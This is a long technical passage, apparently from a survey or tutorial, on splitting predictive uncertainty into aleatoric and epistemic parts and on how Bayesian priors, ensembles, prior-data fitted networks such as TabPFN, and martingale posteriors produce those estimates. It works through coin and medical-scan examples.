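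Var(y) = E[σ²] + Var(μ).

Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal used this form for computer vision in 2017. Suppose one model predicts that a fracture will heal in 40 days with a standard deviation of 3, and another predicts 50 days with a standard deviation of 5. The aleatoric part is the average of the two variances, 9 and 25, which is 17. The two means each lie 5 days from their average of 45, so the epistemic part is 25. The total variance is 42, which gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 days.

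Entropy is more awkward in regression because, as Alamri and colleagues point out, the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative and depends on the scale of measurement. A bell-shaped prediction with a standard deviation of 0.1 days has an entropy of about −1.3 bits, but about 3.3 bits when expressed in hours. Mutual information doesn't change with the units, so only the total and aleatoric scores have this problem.

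With more than two labels, variance has no obvious single value, because labels such as "cast", "surgery" and "no cast" are not numbers. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) treat each label as a yes-or-no question, split the variance for each one into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and add up the results if they need an overall score. The separate scores can also be useful. In one example, an ensemble classified a scan of a cancer patient, and both parts were low for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could therefore ask experts to label more scans of those two cancers rather than melanoma.

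### Six axioms and the uniform belief

Under both formulas, belief C has a much lower epistemic score than belief B, which Wimmer and colleagues find hard to accept. Statisticians often use the uniform distribution, belief C, as a prior for someone who knows nothing, and such a person's uncertainty should presumably be epistemic. But under the entropy split, 72% of it is aleatoric. Belief B gets the highest possible epistemic score, even though someone who holds it already knows that the scan is clear-cut.

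They turn this and similar complaints into axioms, properties that any measure of these uncertainties should have. The table gives the axioms in plain words and the results for two labels. Most of the results come from Wimmer and colleagues and from Sale and colleagues, who disagree about Axiom 3.

| Axiom | Requirement | Entropy split | Variance split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No score is negative | meets it | meets it |
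| 1 | The epistemic score is 0 if the belief allows only one value of p | meets it | meets it |
| 2 | The total and epistemic scores are highest for the uniform belief | total ties for highest; epistemic breaks it | total ties for highest; epistemic breaks it |
| 3 | Spreading out a belief without moving its mean never lowers the total or epistemic score (weak form), or always raises both (strict form) | total meets only the weak form; epistemic meets the strict form | total meets only the weak form; epistemic meets the strict form |
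| 4 | Moving a belief towards even odds, without changing its shape, raises the total and aleatoric scores | total meets it; aleatoric can break it | meets it |
| 5 | Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves the epistemic score the same | breaks it | meets it |

Wimmer and colleagues claim that mutual information can violate Axiom 3, while Sale and colleagues state a theorem that it doesn't. The theorem is right about the epistemic score, h(p̄) − E[h(p)]. Spreading out a belief without changing its mean leaves h(p̄) the same and lowers E[h(p)], because h curves downwards, so the score rises. Wimmer and colleagues' example goes from a belief split evenly between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief. The mean falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so the axiom doesn't apply, and the epistemic score rises anyway, from about 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

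A deeper problem with the list is that Axiom 2 conflicts with Axiom 3. We can turn belief C into B by moving a fraction p of the weight at each value p to 1 and the rest to 0. For example, 70% of the weight at p = 0.7 moves to p = 1 and the other 30% to p = 0, so its mean is still 0.7. This spreads out C without changing its mean, so the strict form of Axiom 3 requires B to have a higher epistemic score than C. But Axiom 2 requires C to have the highest score of all, so no formula can satisfy both. Under the weak form, B and C would have to tie.

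This affects how much we can conclude when a formula fails an axiom. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, adopt the variance split partly because they believe it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. The variance split does avoid the violation of Axiom 5, but it must break Axiom 2 because it satisfies the strict form of Axiom 3 for the epistemic score.

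Axiom 5 concerns beliefs with the same spread but different locations. A belief uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 and one uniform between 0.6 and 1 are equally wide, and the variance split gives both an epistemic score of 0.013. The entropy split gives about 0.039 bits to the first and 0.068 to the second. Wimmer and colleagues make the same point by shifting the first belief a shorter distance, to the interval between 0.45 and 0.85, and report that the entropy-based score rises from 0.04 to 0.08. The formula gives 0.043 for the second value, so their conclusion holds but the effect is much smaller than they report.

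This is because log-loss penalizes errors more heavily near 0 and 1. Consider two reports that are each off by ten percentage points. Reporting 40% when p is 0.5 adds about 0.03 bits to the expected log-loss, while reporting 89% when p is 0.99 adds about 0.12 bits. Under the Brier score, each adds 0.01. So whether Axiom 5 is reasonable depends on whether the difference between 89% and 99% matters more than the difference between 40% and 50%, as it probably does for someone estimating the risk of a rare disaster.

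### The aleatoric score is an estimate

Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding the two components together. They argue that a learner who has seen no data should have the highest possible total uncertainty and the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum and the total is the sum of the two components, the aleatoric component has to be zero, even though the outcome may really be random. They suggest that subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives, at best, a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

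This argument depends on the disputed Axiom 2, but part of the objection doesn't. The true aleatoric uncertainty of a scan is h(p) at its actual p, which nobody knows. The aleatoric score averages h(p) over the learner's beliefs about p, so it can be too high or too low. For example, someone with belief B gives a scan an aleatoric score of 0, which is one bit too low if doctors are evenly split.

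The aleatoric score also changes as data arrive, although aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be the part that data can't reduce. Suppose we start from belief C and ten doctors look at the same scan. If seven call for a cast and three don't, the belief becomes Beta(8, 4), and the aleatoric score rises from 0.72 to 0.86 bits. If all ten call for a cast, it drops to 0.36. In both cases, the epistemic score falls from 0.28 to less than 0.06. A high aleatoric score early in learning is therefore weak evidence that more data would be useless.

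Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. In three of the four combinations of data set and method, the aleatoric score started high and fell as the amount of data increased, although they had expected it to climb towards a steady value. When they shrank the images until accuracy collapsed, the epistemic score mostly stayed very low. The training method also affects these results, so the formula may not be responsible for all of them. In one test, unfamiliar shapes raised both scores for an ensemble, but almost only the epistemic score for a method that approximates the posterior around a single network.

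### Measuring how far a belief has to move

One response is to change the axioms. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, keep most of the original list but drop the requirement that the uniform belief have the highest epistemic score. They reason that if a belief allows only clear-cut values of p, all of its uncertainty is epistemic, and that this uncertainty is greatest when the weights are equal, as in B. Yusuf Sale and Eyke Hüllermeier worked on both papers, so two of the people who helped write the first list soon revised it.

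They then define each kind of uncertainty by how far the belief is from having none of it. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which treats a distribution as a pile of earth and measures how much earth has to move and how far. For two labels, this comes to:

- total: the average distance to move all the weight to p = 0 or all of it to p = 1, whichever is nearer
- aleatoric: the average distance to move each piece of weight to whichever end is nearer to it
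- epistemic: the average distance to gather all the weight at one value of p, choosing that value to make the distance as short as possible

For belief C, the average distance moved is 0.5 if everything goes to one end, 0.25 if each value goes to its nearer end, and 0.25 if everything goes to 0.5. Belief A has an aleatoric score of 0.5 and an epistemic score of 0, and B has the reverse. Sale and colleagues prove that the three measures satisfy all of their revised axioms.

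The aleatoric and epistemic scores don't always sum to the total. If the belief is uniform between 0.6 and 1, every value is nearer to 1 than to 0, so the total and aleatoric scores both equal the average distance to 1, which is 0.2. The epistemic score is the average distance to 0.8, which is 0.1. The two components therefore sum to 0.3, although the total is 0.2. Anyone who shares Wimmer and colleagues' doubts about adding the components may see this as an advantage of the formula, but it means that the epistemic score is not the epistemic share of the total.

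### Every loss has its own split

The entropy and variance splits have a common form, which explains most of their differences. In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues define the components for any loss:

- Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that someone can achieve knowing only the belief.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that someone can achieve after learning p, averaged over the belief.
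- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference.

Log-loss gives the entropy split, and the Brier score gives the variance split. The definition also works for losses from a practical decision, where the epistemic score equals the value of learning p. The last two rows of the table below use the doctor's losses. In the first of these rows, either mistake has a loss of 1. In the second, omitting a needed cast has a loss of 5 and applying an unneeded one has a loss of 1. Each pair of numbers gives the aleatoric score, then the epistemic score.

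| Loss | Total for A, B and C | A | B | C | Epistemic share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss (bits) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.72, 0.28 | 28% |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 0.17, 0.08 | 33% |
| 1 for either mistake | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 50% |
| 5 for omitting, 1 for a needless cast | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.42, 0.08 | 17% |

The result is the same in every row for A and B, but the epistemic share for C ranges from a sixth to a half, even though the belief doesn't change. So it makes little sense to ask what percentage of someone's uncertainty is epistemic without specifying a loss.

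The general form also shows why these formulas never rank C above B. For any loss, the lowest expected loss for a known p is the lowest of a set of straight lines, one for each possible act or report, so it never curves upwards. This means that spreading out a belief can't raise the average of this lowest loss, so the epistemic score, which is the rest of the total, can't fall. Because B is a spread-out version of C, knowing p is worth at least as much under B as under C, whatever the decision. No formula based on the value of knowing p can therefore be the measure of ignorance that Wimmer and colleagues want.

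Other researchers have built similar families of measures. Paul Hofman and colleagues based a split on proper scoring rules in 2024. Nikita Kotelevskii and colleagues, and later Alexander Fishkov and colleagues, started from the loss of a forecast under the true probabilities. Because those probabilities are unknown, they substituted different estimates, each of which produced another measure. Alamri and colleagues list five versions of epistemic uncertainty that all use the Kullback-Leibler divergence and differ in which distributions they compare and in what order.

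These versions can differ greatly. In 2019, Andrey Malinin proposed comparing the models with each other instead of with their average. Under belief C, this expected pairwise divergence is about 0.72 bits, compared with 0.28 for mutual information. Under belief B, it is infinite, because one candidate gives a probability of 0 to an outcome to which the other gives a probability of 1. Alamri and colleagues prove that the expected pairwise divergence is roughly twice the mutual information when the models' predictions are close together, so the choice between the two measures matters most when the models disagree strongly.

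### Deriving the components from a subjective risk

Alamri and colleagues object to proposing an uncertainty measure and then defending it with axioms. They think one should first decide how to evaluate a model and then derive the components from that decision. They start from a quantity they call subjective risk. Ordinary risk scores the model's forecast against outcomes drawn from the world, whereas subjective risk scores the true probabilities, treated as the forecast, against outcomes drawn from the model's own distribution. Subjective risk is high when the model gives high probability to outcomes that rarely happen.

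Averaged over the candidate models, the subjective risk splits into three terms:

expected subjective risk = bias + variance + average entropy.

The bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. The variance is the average distance between each model's prediction and the average prediction. "Entropy" here has a broader meaning than usual: the lowest expected loss a model could achieve if its own prediction were true. Under log-loss, the variance term is the mutual information and the last term is the ordinary average entropy, so together they give the entropy split. Under the Brier score, the same two terms give the variance split.

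Suppose the true p is 0.7 and we use the Brier score. Beliefs A, B and C all have a mean of 0.5, so the bias is 0.2², or 0.04. The other two terms add up to 0.25, divided as before, so the expected subjective risk is 0.29 for all three beliefs.

Alamri and colleagues use this to answer the axioms, which they argue are requirements about which loss to use. The total score does not depend on the spread of a belief because the variance and entropy terms always add up to the entropy of the average prediction. Belief B has a higher epistemic score than C because each of its candidates is as far from the average as it can be. Axiom 5 requires the epistemic score to stay the same when a belief moves, which is natural under the Brier score but not under log-loss.

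This derivation is a good explanation of why the formulas disagree, but it doesn't show which loss to pick. Nor is it needed to get the two components, since Sale and colleagues' definition gives the same ones without using the true probabilities. The derivation does add the bias term, which reveals a limit of every split. If all the members of an ensemble give a probability of 99% when the truth is 50%, they agree completely, so their epistemic score is 0 under any of these formulas. The error is all in the bias, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true p.

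Researchers disagree about what to call that error. According to Alamri and colleagues, a 2026 position paper by Sebastian Jimenez and colleagues counts bias as epistemic uncertainty, because a better model could reduce it, and concludes that current methods are incomplete. Alamri and colleagues prefer to assess bias separately, by comparison with reality. Jimenez's group has a point, because the ensemble lacks knowledge of p. But the score describes the ensemble's belief, which contains no doubt for a formula to measure.

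Even the meaning of disagreement between models depends on how the ensemble will be used. Alamri and colleagues compare two cases. If a company will deploy one member and hasn't chosen which, disagreement is uncertainty about the choice, and they count it as epistemic. If the company will deploy the average of all the members, that choice disappears, and the same disagreement becomes part of the entropy of a single combined prediction, which people would usually call aleatoric. The expected loss is the same in both cases. Averaging adds no information about the scan, so someone who wants to know whether more data would help should still look at the members separately, even if only their average is deployed.

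### What a user chooses

Choosing a formula means choosing which errors in a probability matter, and that can change which cases look most worth investigating. Suppose a clinic can get a panel of doctors to determine p for one of two patients. The clinic's belief about p is uniform between 0.6 and 1 for the first patient and uniform between 0.25 and 0.75 for the second. The entropy split gives the first patient the higher epistemic score (0.068 bits versus 0.062), while the variance split gives the second patient the higher score (0.021 versus 0.013).

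Which is right depends on the treatment. If either mistake has a loss of 1, the clinic should treat whenever p exceeds 0.5. The first patient should then be treated whatever p is, so learning p does not reduce the expected loss. For the second patient, learning p reduces it by 0.125. Now suppose the treatment is an operation, and that operating needlessly has a loss of 4 while omitting a needed operation has a loss of 1. The clinic should then operate only if p exceeds 0.8. Learning p reduces the expected loss by 0.25 for the first patient but not at all for the second, whose p is certain to be below 0.8. No single score could therefore rank the patients correctly for both treatments.

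A user who knows the decision can therefore put its losses into the general form instead of using the standard formulas. Often the decision isn't known in advance, or people will use the same prediction for different decisions. The variance split is then a reasonable default. This is because, if the losses from a needless and an omitted treatment always add up to 1, it is proportional to the average value of learning p over all decision thresholds between 0 and 1. Log-loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which suits people who care about the difference between a small risk and a tiny one.

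For some purposes, the choice between variance and entropy makes little difference. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on one set of images and tested whether the epistemic score was higher for images from another set. When the networks were trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, a random digit scored higher than a random item of clothing about 88% of the time with variance and 90% with entropy. In three other pairings, the two formulas differed by one percentage point or less. Accuracy also improved nearly identically under both formulas as the model declined to answer more of its most uncertain cases. These tests only require a formula to put cases in roughly the right order, so they cannot show whether 0.28 is a better epistemic score for belief C than 0.08.

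Expressing ignorance in Wimmer and colleagues' sense requires a different measure. One candidate is the entropy of the distribution over p, which is highest for the uniform belief. But it is minus infinity for both A and B, so it can't distinguish someone who knows that the odds are even from someone who has no idea which way a clear-cut case will go. With a Beta distribution, it is simpler to report the two parameters, because their sum, read as a count of labels, shows how firmly the belief is held.

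## Stating a prior and computing a second-order prediction from it

All of these formulas start from a second-order prediction, so someone has to produce one. The Bayesian method has four steps:

1. State a prior over the model's parameters.
2. Write down the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the parameters.
3. Multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale the result so that its weights sum to 1. This is the posterior.
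4. For a new input, calculate p under each value of the parameters. The posterior weights on the parameters become weights on p, and the resulting distribution over p is the second-order prediction.

### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin with unknown probability p of heads lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. Each head multiplies the likelihood by p and each tail multiplies it by 1 − p, so the likelihood is p³(1 − p)⁷. Multiplying a Beta(a, b) prior by this likelihood adds 3 to the exponent of p and 7 to the exponent of 1 − p, so the posterior is Beta(a + 3, b + 7).

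Someone who starts from belief C, or Beta(1, 1), ends up with Beta(4, 8), which has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Someone who thinks most coins are roughly fair might start from Beta(10, 10) and end up with Beta(13, 17), which has a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Under the variance split, the first person's epistemic score is 0.017 and the second's is 0.008.

Both people saw the same tosses and made no mistakes, yet one reports twice as much epistemic uncertainty as the other, so this measure of uncertainty depends on the prior as well as the data. The prior matters less as data accumulate. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two posterior means are 0.300 and 0.304, and both posterior standard deviations are about 0.014.

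### A prior on parameters is also a prior on probabilities

A coin has no inputs, so the fourth step changes nothing. It matters in logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no labels, in which

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx)).

Here x is an input, such as how much more swollen a wrist is than average, and α + βx is the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose the posterior fixes α = 0 and splits its weight equally between β = 0.5 and β = 2. At x = 0, both values of β give p = 50%, so there is no epistemic uncertainty. At x = 2, they give 73% and 98%. The same posterior over parameters can therefore produce different epistemic uncertainty for different patients.

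The prior over parameters turns into a prior over p in the same way, sometimes with surprising results. A modeller who has no strong opinion about the intercept α may choose a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, because it allows almost any plausible value. At x = 0, p is above 99% when α is above ln 99, or about 4.6, and below 1% when α is below −4.6. Both thresholds are less than half a standard deviation from the mean, so about 65% of the prior's weight is on probabilities below 1% or above 99%, and only 17% is on probabilities between 10% and 90%. A prior meant to assume little is therefore close to belief B. Under the variance split, 84% of the uncertainty is epistemic before any data arrive, compared with 33% for belief C.

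The table gives the mean and standard deviation of p for a coin under each of the three priors.

| Prior | Before any tosses | After 3 heads and 7 tails | After 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50, 0.29 | 0.33, 0.13 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.50, 0.11 | 0.43, 0.09 | 0.33, 0.08 |
| Normal on the log-odds, standard deviation 10 | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.30, 0.14 | 0.01, 0.03 |

The normal prior does little harm when the tosses include both heads and tails, but after ten tosses that all land tails, it leads to near certainty that the coin will never land heads. Ten tosses are hardly enough evidence for that conclusion.

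A standard deviation of 1.5 would have given a nearly flat prior over probabilities between 10% and 90%. But no standard deviation is right for every model, because adding inputs makes the prior more extreme even if nobody's opinion has changed. Adding nine inputs, each equal to 1 and with its own coefficient under the same wide prior, raises the share of prior weight below 1% or above 99% from 65% to 88%. A modeller can check for this before seeing any data by drawing parameters from the prior and looking at the probabilities they imply.

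### Priors on weights and priors on functions

A neural network has the same problem on a larger scale. It may have millions of parameters, called weights, and a single weight means nothing by itself. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) say the usual choice is an isotropic Gaussian prior, which gives every weight the same normal distribution, independently of the others. They doubt that this prior reflects anyone's real beliefs.

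To find a better prior, they examined the weights of ordinarily trained networks. In image networks, neighbouring weights were strongly correlated, and in fully connected networks, extreme weights were more common than under a normal distribution. Building these patterns into the prior improved performance on several sets of images. But such a prior describes the weights that training tends to produce, and a doctor can't tell from it what assumptions it implies about the probability that a wrist needs a cast.

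Researchers have disagreed about how much the weight prior matters. According to *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that Bayesian networks performed poorly and called for better weight priors, while Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued that the architecture already supplies enough prior knowledge. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out that the architecture and the weight prior together determine a prior over functions from inputs to predictions. Changing the weight prior can drastically change the uncertainty for inputs unlike the training data. People most want a warning on those inputs, and the training data do little to correct a bad prior there.

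The modeller can instead state the prior over functions directly. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that lets the modeller specify, for example, how smoothly predictions should vary with the input. The modeller then has to make a network with ordinary weights follow that prior. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this is hard partly because many settings of the weights give the same function. For instance, swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions.

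*FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin and Pförtner, 2024) trains a network under a Gaussian-process prior and then approximates the posterior around the result. *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* (Lin, Watson and colleagues, 2023) places a Dirichlet prior directly on the predicted probabilities. This comes closest to letting someone state belief C for a scan and have the network start from it. *On out-of-distribution detection* warns that, in practice, methods of this kind need a chosen set of inputs on which to enforce the prior. For an input unlike anything in that set, the assumptions may again be whatever the weights imply.

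### Approximating the posterior

Multiplying a prior by a likelihood is easy for a coin, but *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) describes the exact calculation as generally infeasible for modern deep networks. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many settings of the weights, sampling each region about in proportion to its posterior probability. It can get arbitrarily close to the posterior if it runs long enough, but that may take far too long for a large network. Developers therefore use approximations that require less computation.

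Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family, usually one in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution. The fitting procedure balances matching the data against a penalty for moving away from the prior. Treating weights as independent can understate their uncertainty. Suppose the true posterior for two weights is normal with a correlation of 0.9. The closest independent version, by the usual measure, has only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the true variance for each weight, so each standard deviation is less than half what it should be. Representing the posterior accurately would require a richer family, and more data would not fix the approximation.

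The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and approximates the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same log-density curvature there. For the coin with a Beta(1, 1) prior, the approximation has its peak at 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.145, while the exact posterior has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.13. This is close for such a crude method, but it puts about 2% of the probability on negative values of p, which working with log-odds avoids. Cinquin and Pförtner note that the method scales to large models and doesn't alter the trained network's predictions, but that the prior strongly affects the result. The method also describes only one peak, whereas a network's posterior usually has many.

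Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on for predictions too, running the network repeatedly and treating the spread of its outputs as posterior uncertainty. They derived this as a form of variational inference. The user chooses what share of the units to switch off, and this choice acts partly as a prior. If the share stays fixed, the outputs can keep varying however much data the network is trained on, whereas the exact posterior for a coin's probability of heads narrows as tosses accumulate.

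### Are ensembles Bayesian?

The usual deep ensemble has no explicit prior. A developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *Flowing with Confidence* presents the ensemble as an approximation to the posterior, with each network at one of the posterior's peaks.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) acknowledges that ensembles seem less principled than Bayesian neural networks but argues that the two are connected through empirical Bayes, which uses the data to choose the prior. In the coin example, the prior that makes 3 heads in 10 tosses most probable puts all its weight on p = 0.3. The posterior does too, so the epistemic score is 0. An ensemble of coin models also scores 0, because the loss has a single minimum and every member ends up there. The members would agree regardless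 of the number of tosses.

Neural networks in an ensemble make different predictions because training can reach different low points of the loss. Their predictions often differ most where data are scarce, which makes the spread useful, but its size need not match the posterior from any prior stated in advance. An ensemble can therefore be Bayesian in the sense that it averages over a distribution of models, without expressing what someone believed before seeing the data.

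*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) adds some of the missing spread by putting an approximate posterior around each member instead of treating it as a single point. For the coin, a Laplace approximation around each member would restore a standard deviation of 0.145. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combines such members by the law of total variance, weighting each one by the probability of its model. Weighting the members equally, as most people do, therefore assumes that their models are equally probable.

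### Networks trained on a simulated prior

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced the prior-data fitted network (PFN), which learns to make Bayesian predictions without calculating a posterior. The developers write a program that generates artificial datasets from a prior. For each dataset, the network receives some labelled examples and predicts the labels of others. Training minimises the log-loss of these predictions over millions of datasets.

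For the coin, the program would repeatedly draw p from the uniform distribution, toss a coin with that p eleven times, show the network ten of the results and ask it to predict the eleventh. Among simulated coins that landed heads 3 times in 10, a third land heads on the next toss, so the log-loss is lowest when the network predicts one third, the mean of Beta(4, 8). The network doesn't need to be told p. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network takes a real dataset as input. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the advantage as training once, whereas MCMC and variational inference have to start again for each new dataset.

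The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. *TabPFN* (2022) reports that on 18 small numerical datasets, the first version took less than a second to make predictions competitive with those of automated systems given an hour. Its prior is a simulator that generates tables from random networks of causes and effects and from random neural networks. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) adds that the prior of a rival, TabICL, also includes patterns like those of decision trees. Later versions of TabPFN also simulate missing values, outliers and irrelevant columns, according to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). The latest releases are versions 3 and 3.5, which *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies to a field that TabPFN's designers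 did not need to consider.

The network can fail to learn the right predictions for its prior, or the prior can be wrong for the data. Learning seems to go well in cases that researchers can check. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a trained network with the exact Bayesian estimator for priors that contain only 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions, and finds that the two differ by much less than the exact estimator's own excess error. It is harder to establish whether the prior fits the data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) cautions that calibration holds only for tasks whose structure the simulator captures adequately. A bank that uses TabPFN accepts a prior that somebody else wrote as a program, and may find it difficult to tell what that program assumes about loans.

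A PFN also returns only the averaged probability. After 3 heads in 10, it predicts 33%, just as it would if p were known to be one third. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) objects to PFN documentation that advertises readily available uncertainty estimates, since only total uncertainty is readily available. Training several PFNs and comparing them wouldn't help much, because five perfectly trained networks would all predict 33% for the coin, even though the posterior standard deviation of p is 0.13.

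### Simulating the future instead of stating a prior

In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) argue that we are uncertain about p only because we haven't seen the rest of the tosses. If we had seen an endless sequence, we would know p, because it would be the share of heads. They therefore recover the missing spread by simulating the rest of the sequence many times and measuring how much the share of heads varies.

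To simulate the coin, we set the probability that the next toss is heads to (1 + heads so far) / (2 + tosses so far). After 3 heads in 10 tosses, this is 4/12. We draw a result with that probability, add it to the record as if it were real, and apply the rule again. A simulated head raises the next probability to 5/13, and a tail lowers it to 4/13. After thousands of steps, the share of heads settles near a value that differs each time we restart from the same ten tosses. The distribution of these final shares is Beta(4, 8), the posterior we got from a uniform prior.

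This agreement follows from Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem. Fong and colleagues then drop the requirement that the rule come from a prior and a likelihood, and allow any rule whose simulated sequences settle down. One sufficient condition is that the rule is a martingale, which means that the next prediction equals the current one on average. The coin rule meets this condition, since ⅓ × 5/13 + ⅔ × 4/13 = ⅓. Fong and colleagues see an advantage in making assumptions about future observations, which people can understand, rather than about parameters that may have no meaning outside the model.

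But someone still has to choose the rule. The Bayesian bootstrap, an older rule, draws each new toss at random from all the tosses recorded so far. After 3 heads in 10, it leads to Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.14. After ten tails, it simulates only tails, which leaves no uncertainty about the probability of heads. So a predictive rule that replaces the prior still contains an assumption, though one that may be easier to examine.

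A PFN is a rule for predicting the next observation, so it is a natural candidate for this method. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a network on simulated coin flips, with a uniform prior on each coin's probability of heads. When they had it generate sequences without any initial flips, the share of heads in each sequence was distributed almost uniformly. When they first supplied 5 heads and 27 tails, the shares closely followed the correct posterior, Beta(6, 28). The network had therefore learned the intended prior and updated it correctly.

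However, a network can end up with a different prior from the one its developer programmed. In related experiments, researchers generated the training data from a fixed collection of tasks, such as urns with particular mixtures of colours, so the correct prior contained only those tasks. When the collection was large enough, the trained network acted as if its prior were the broader distribution from which the researchers had drawn the tasks. Aswadi and colleagues found the same pattern when they recovered the priors by simulation.

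Fortini and colleagues avoid simulation by looking at how much the network's prediction moved as it received each real observation. If Δₖ is the change at the k-th of n observations, they estimate the epistemic variance as

(1/n²) × Σₖ k² Δₖ².

With a Beta prior, the kth observation moves the prediction by roughly the difference between the outcome and the previous prediction, divided by k. Multiplying by k undoes that division, so the sum of squares measures how variable the outcomes are, and dividing it by n² gives approximately p(1 − p)/n. The estimate is meant for large datasets. For the ten tosses HTTHTTTHTT, applying it to the exact coin rule's predictions gives a standard deviation of 0.11, while the exact posterior's is 0.13. For a sequence of 200 tosses, Fortini and colleagues show that the estimate closely matches the exact posterior.

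TabPFN poses another difficulty because several studies have found that it isn't a martingale, meaning that its average future prediction drifts away from its present one. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, therefore use TabPFN only for the first prediction and a fixed mathematical rule for all later updates. In simulations where they could calculate the exact posterior, their 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average, but as little as about 80% of the time in some settings with 50 training examples.

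On eight real datasets, Nagler and Rügamer's intervals for a high quantile of the outcome covered the reference value 79% to 99% of the time, compared with 57% to 90% for intervals from refitting TabPFN to resampled data. The true value was unknown, so the reference value came from another PFN with four times as much data. The test would therefore not detect an error common to both networks. Nagler and Rügamer also found that artificially narrowing TabPFN's first prediction reduced coverage, so any overconfidence in that prediction carries over to their intervals.

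In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) instead use TabPFN at every step, despite the drift, and check whether the simulations converge. They aimed for 95% coverage of the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions. Coverage was between 90% and 100% on nine real datasets with numerical outcomes, but only 78% to 91% on four simulated problems with yes-or-no outcomes. They report that TabMGP often beats standard Bayesian inference, with the largest gap on a wine dataset, where coverage was 93% for TabMGP and 9% for standard Bayesian inference.

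That comparison is weaker than it looks because the main Bayesian baseline uses the data twice. Its prior is a normal distribution centred on the estimate from the data, with the spread that the same data imply. Updating this prior on those data roughly halves the variance, which is consistent with the reported sizes of the credible sets. The results support TabMGP as a workable approximation for moderate amounts of data, but they provide much less evidence about how it compares with a prior stated before seeing the data.

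### When no single prior can be defended

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single distribution cannot fully express ignorance. They say a prior chosen without evidence can bias learning for a long time, and that posteriors may look the same for someone who knows nothing and someone with weak evidence. The coin example supports the second point, since Beta(1, 1) may describe someone who has seen no tosses or someone who started near Beta(0, 0) and has seen one head and one tail.

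Statisticians have tried to avoid arbitrary choices by using "uninformative" priors. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) calls this name misleading because such priors can seriously bias an analysis. If p is the probability of heads, a uniform prior on p gives a 50% chance that p², the probability of two heads in a row, is below 0.25, while a uniform prior on p² gives a 25% chance. A uniform prior on p therefore favors low values of p².

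Harold Jeffreys designed his prior not to change with the choice of scale, so Manchingal and colleagues are mistaken when they claim that it does too. They are right that it has another defect, which is that it depends on how the experimenter decided when to stop. If the plan was to toss the coin ten times, Jeffreys' prior leads to a mean of 0.32 after 3 heads. If the plan was to stop at the third head, and that came on the tenth toss, the mean is 0.29, although the results are the same.

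Someone who can't decide between two priors may use a weighted mixture of them. If Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 10) each start with a weight of 50%, the ten tosses shift the weights to 42% and 58%, because the data are slightly more probable under the second prior. The posterior has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.12. This is often a sensible compromise, but the mixture is itself a single prior, and a critic can ask where the weights came from.

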